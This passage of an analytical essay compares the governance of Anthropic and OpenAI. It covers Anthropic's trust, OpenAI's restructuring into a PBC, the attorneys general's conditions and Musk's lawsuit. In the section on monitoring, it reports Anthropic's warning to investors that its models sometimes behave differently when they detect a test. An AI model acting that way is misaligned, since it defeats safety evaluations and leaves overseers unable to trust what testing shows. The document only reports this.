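Most critics expect the trust to be too weak. A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review* used "amoral drift" to describe the tendency of AI companies with unusual, socially minded structures to return to pursuing profit. On this view, the company could drift even with the trust in place, because it needs enormous sums of money and scarce talent, and the people who supply them gradually shape what its leaders consider reasonable.

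Gadinis pointed out to Ortutay that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions for the directors or management. If they disagree with a decision, they have to go to the effort of removing directors, and they may be unable to remove a majority. It is also unclear which decisions reach the board. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas said he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

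The trust's membership has also changed. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. The four trustees at the time of the listing were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The criticism fairly describes their careers, but trustees who mainly choose and remove directors may need judgment and independence more than technical knowledge.

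In 2026 Fried and Reiter warned of the opposite danger, citing Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response, and Unilever transferred the Israeli business to a local owner, who kept selling there. Fried and Reiter concluded that the board had harmed both the investors and its own mission.

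The example of the Ben & Jerry's board supports Anthropic's decision to include a way to bypass the trustees, who bear none of the financial cost of a mistake. The comparison is limited, though, because that board was responsible for the mission of one brand within a much larger group, while the trust's appointees are ordinary directors of the whole company and must balance stockholders' interests against others. They are therefore less likely to ignore the cost of a decision, but also less likely to insist on an expensive one.

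Anthropic makes a modest case for the design. It expects public benefit and commercial success to coincide most of the time, since safety research requires advanced models and those require revenue. The trust is meant for extreme events and to give executives a reason to test for catastrophic risks before they rush to be first. The company also presents its own conduct as evidence. In their prospectus letter, the founders write that it gave up substantial revenue by withholding its most capable model until it had built adequate safeguards. At the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to bend to business or political pressure. Withholding the model shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up revenue for caution, but because they chose to do so themselves, it does not show whether the trust could have forced them to.

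Kreps told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, for example if Chinese competitors win customers with models that answer anything. She also doubts that people in Silicon Valley, who are convinced their work is good for humanity, will know how to measure whether it is.

In *Berkeley Law professor*, an essay for *Fortune*, Gadinis (2026) identifies monitoring as Anthropic's weakest point. A board protected from stock market pressure can still fail to learn what is going wrong. Anthropic has warned investors that its models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, that it does not monitor every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Gadinis expects the listing to help because securities law and investors' questions will force the company to disclose more. The trustees will also be able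 to read those disclosures, and may come to depend on them for information about safety, since the company can lawfully withhold some of the information they request.

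## OpenAI's move from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Unlike Anthropic, which started as a PBC and added a trust, OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later adopted the PBC form. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded it in 2015 under Delaware law. A Delaware nonprofit has no stockholders, and its directors owe their duties to a charitable mission. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work better than people, benefits all of humanity.

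### The capped-profit company and the 2023 crisis

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed. They set up a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. Under the company's operating agreement, its duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (quoted in Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*), which is a stronger commitment than a PBC's balancing duty.

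OpenAI also capped what investors could earn, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. If one of them had invested $10 million and its share of the profits eventually came to $1.5 billion, it would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $500 million. OpenAI has since removed the caps, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains, so that investor could now keep the full $1.5 billion. The nonprofit therefore lost its claim to most of the money in the extreme case where AI makes its owners richer than any company ever has.

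In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a broader version of the idea, called the Windfall Clause. AI companies would pledge to share their profits if these ever reached an extreme level, such as 1% of the world's economic output. The clause would apply to a company's total profits, whereas OpenAI's caps limited each investor's return.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board clearly had the legal power to fire him, but it could not enforce its decision without losing most of the company's staff. A *Harvard Law Review* survey,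 *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, takes the episode as a sign that OpenAI may already have moved far from its original commitments.

### The plan to give up control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a PBC that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own stock in the PBC, pay for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science, and have no more say over AI than any other minority stockholder.

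Investors who had put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, half of which OpenAI could lose if it did not restructure and lift the caps.

OpenAI therefore had to work out what the nonprofit should receive for giving up control. In January 2025 press reports put the proposed stake at about $30 billion. The next month Musk, who by then ran a competitor and was suing OpenAI, led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board refused, saying that OpenAI was not for sale. The offer made $30 billion look low, because the right to direct a company is worth more than a minority share of its profits. A rival's bid was a poor guide to the true price, and a charity does not have to sell to the highest bidder. But its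 directors cannot sell its property for less than it is worth, and the bid gave regulators a figure to compare with the proposed stake.

The same problem arose in the 1990s with Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. The insurer moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint, and state regulators insisted that the value belonged to the public. In 1996 more than $3 billion went to two new health foundations. The precedent helps with setting a price but not with the loss of control. Grants can do much of the good that a charitable insurer did, but OpenAI's nonprofit existed to influence how people build a particular technology.

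### Three objections and a reversal

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities on the public's behalf. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, sent in April 2025, urged them to demand that OpenAI explain how the plan would serve its mission and to protect the nonprofit's control. A separate coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had petitioned California's attorney general that month. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the coalition had "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

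By then OpenAI had already announced, on May 5, that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC. Altman's first plan had failed largely because of the two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the company changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from both of them.

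A week later Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote to them again, arguing that a promise of "control" meant little without details. It had three objections:

- Weaker duties: the old company had to put the mission first, while a PBC's directors need only balance it against other interests.
- Weaker control: the nonprofit managed the old company but, as a stockholder, could do little more than choose the new one's directors. If it fired them for favoring profit, their replacements would have the same balancing duty and might make the same choice.
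- Weaker enforcement: the attorneys general can act only against the nonprofit's board, so any power it gave up would be out of their reach too.

### Who owns and controls OpenAI now

The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025. Investors and employees exchanged their interests in the capped-profit company for ordinary stock in OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. New investment has since diluted the stakes of the two largest holders.

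| Holder | Share in October 2025 | Approximate value then | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | 22.5% |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | 23.3% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | 54.2% |

OpenAI's announcement of the deal, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), called the Foundation one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever. The Foundation received a stake worth more than Musk had offered without giving up control, though OpenAI's valuation had also risen. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not said how many shares. Whether the exchange was good for the Foundation depends on how much OpenAI earns. The Foundation's earlier stake was reportedly about 2%, so 26% is worth far more if the company does moderately well.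 But if profits had gone far beyond the caps, the old terms would have given the Foundation nearly all of the excess.

The Foundation has announced $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The Decoder traces the plan to OpenAI's earlier People-First AI Fund, which gave $50 million to nonprofits, and to the recommendations of a nonprofit commission that OpenAI had appointed.

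The Foundation controls the PBC through Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint directors. (Anthropic's Class N stock has no vote.) The Foundation can also remove directors. Two-thirds of the stockholders can too, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

Microsoft also had to consent. Its earlier license excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have kept the most powerful systems off the market. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reported that OpenAI's board can no longer decide alone when AGI has arrived, because an independent panel of experts must confirm it. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods end when the panel confirms AGI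 or in 2030, whichever comes first, according to notes on the deal by Lockwood. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirms AGI, and it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

### What the attorneys general required

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the deal in return for a set of commitments. The commitments to California are in a signed contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and those to Delaware are largely the same. The most important one, written into the PBC's charter, changes the directors' duty so that on safety and security issues they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

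The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to make a model safer or stop its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC effectively gives the committee the right to approve the PBC's actions on safety. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but can attend all its board meetings and see the information its directors receive. OpenAI must also keep working to reduce the risks its products pose to teenagers.

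The remaining conditions deal with control and oversight:

- The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit and must publish the OpenAI Charter, the principles it will use to carry out that mission. The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.
- The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or its major assets, issue more Class N stock, weaken the rights of that class, or (with an exception for some acquisitions) give other stock a vote for directors.
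- Within a year of the deal, at least one more Foundation director besides Kolter must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent of management, and only independent directors may sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees. Anyone on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties.
- The PBC must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation decides.
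- The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year.
- The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. It also pays for any experts he hires to review these.

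The reporting condition goes a long way toward meeting Kassoy's complaint about OpenAI's plan, though OpenAI still chooses how to measure its own progress.

### How the objections fared

In November 2025 Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. The objection about directors' duties can be answered for safety and security decisions but not for others. When directors set prices or decide what to lobby for, they have the same balancing duty as at any other PBC. Their duty therefore depends on whether a decision counts as a safety decision. The agreement includes everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, but the fuller description of the committee's powers is in a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published.

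The nonprofit once managed the whole business, but the Foundation now has a veto over safety and a say in who sits on the board. The main concern in Not For Private Gain is the overlap between the two boards. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so the directors were mostly overseeing themselves. Not For Private Gain also warns that the warrant may reward the Foundation for speed when caution might serve the public better. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That overlooks its attempt to do so in 2023, although the outcome does little to support OpenAI's case.

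The stockholders' power to remove directors is hard to use without the Foundation's support. If the Foundation had voted its original 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of all the other shares would have had to vote for it. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter raise the opposite concern, that the Foundation's directors have too much freedom to sacrifice investors' interests.

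The third objection, about enforcement, was answered best. The attorneys general can act if the Foundation's directors keep PBC directors who undermine the mission, or allow a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. California can also sue in San Francisco over a breach of any specific promise, which is much easier to prove than that directors balanced competing interests badly. The Foundation, unlike Anthropic's trust, owns enough stock to sue under the PBC statute, though most of its directors also sit on the PBC's board and would be suing themselves. All of this depends on two elected officials and their successors. Frazier doubts that states have the resources to supervise such companies and would prefer a federal charter for them.

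### Musk's lawsuit and the plan to list

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* describes a brief, filed through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, in which former employees supported holding OpenAI to its nonprofit commitments.

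The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On May 18, a nine-person advisory jury found, after deliberating for two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026), so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

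Three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed papers for a stock market listing. It had not decided on timing and said some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. In an Associated Press report, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, O'Brien (2026) put the company's valuation at $852 billion and noted that the restructuring had helped make a listing possible. A listing would make it easier to sue over the balancing duty, as it did at Anthropic. It would not by itself let new stockholders vote for directors, because the Foundation would have to approve that.

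### A form used backwards

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI has used the PBC form for the reverse of its purpose. Delaware wrote the law for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, but OpenAI was a charity that wanted to make profit legitimate. His abstract of *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, posted by LexBlog, describes three resulting problems. First, the statute protects directors of an ordinary business who give up profit for a cause, but at OpenAI, where the mission was the starting point, it protects directors who give up some of the mission for profit. Second, the clause that spares directors from damages applies to the decisions that most need policing. Third, a mission as vague as benefiting humanity gives a court no standard for judging the balance directors strike.

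This argument is persuasive for commercial decisions but less so for safety, where the charter forbids balancing. The attorneys general can also still pursue the Foundation's directors as directors of a charity. Goldblatt would reply that the worst dangers never reach a formal decision. He lists steady commercial pressure, government demands too strong for a company to resist, and executives who bypass their boards. His example is the February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, in which Anthropic resisted the government's demands and OpenAI, with more elaborate controls, did not visibly do so. He attributes Anthropic's resistance to its leaders' conviction. One dispute cannot prove that, but it is evidence against the idea that more elaborate controls make a company more willing to resist.

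### Comparing companies by what they do

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares the legal structures and conduct of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a public purpose in the charter or a body of trustees made much difference, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave differently from Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation. Lévesque finds that all three say they serve humanity but resolve conflicts "in favor of financial interest". She blames the cost of AI, which forces every developer to keep raising money regardless of its charter.

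*Coming Soon* (2026), a summary published before the report, predicts that stock market listings will weaken the incentive to put the mission first but give outsiders new ways to apply pressure. Listed companies must disclose more under securities law, and activists can buy shares and press for change as stockholders.

Lévesque's three companies are enough to show that an unusual structure does not guarantee unusual conduct, but too few to show that structure has no effect. Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved without its trust, or OpenAI if the December 2024 plan had gone through. The companies compete for the same customers, chips and staff, which would make them behave alike even if their charters did matter. Her finding is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decisions to withhold a model and to resist the Defense Department, both of which put revenue at risk. OpenAI's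 history is in some ways a better test, since one organization has worked under three structures. But over the same years it grew from a small laboratory into one of the world's most valuable companies, and that alone could explain much of the change in its behavior.
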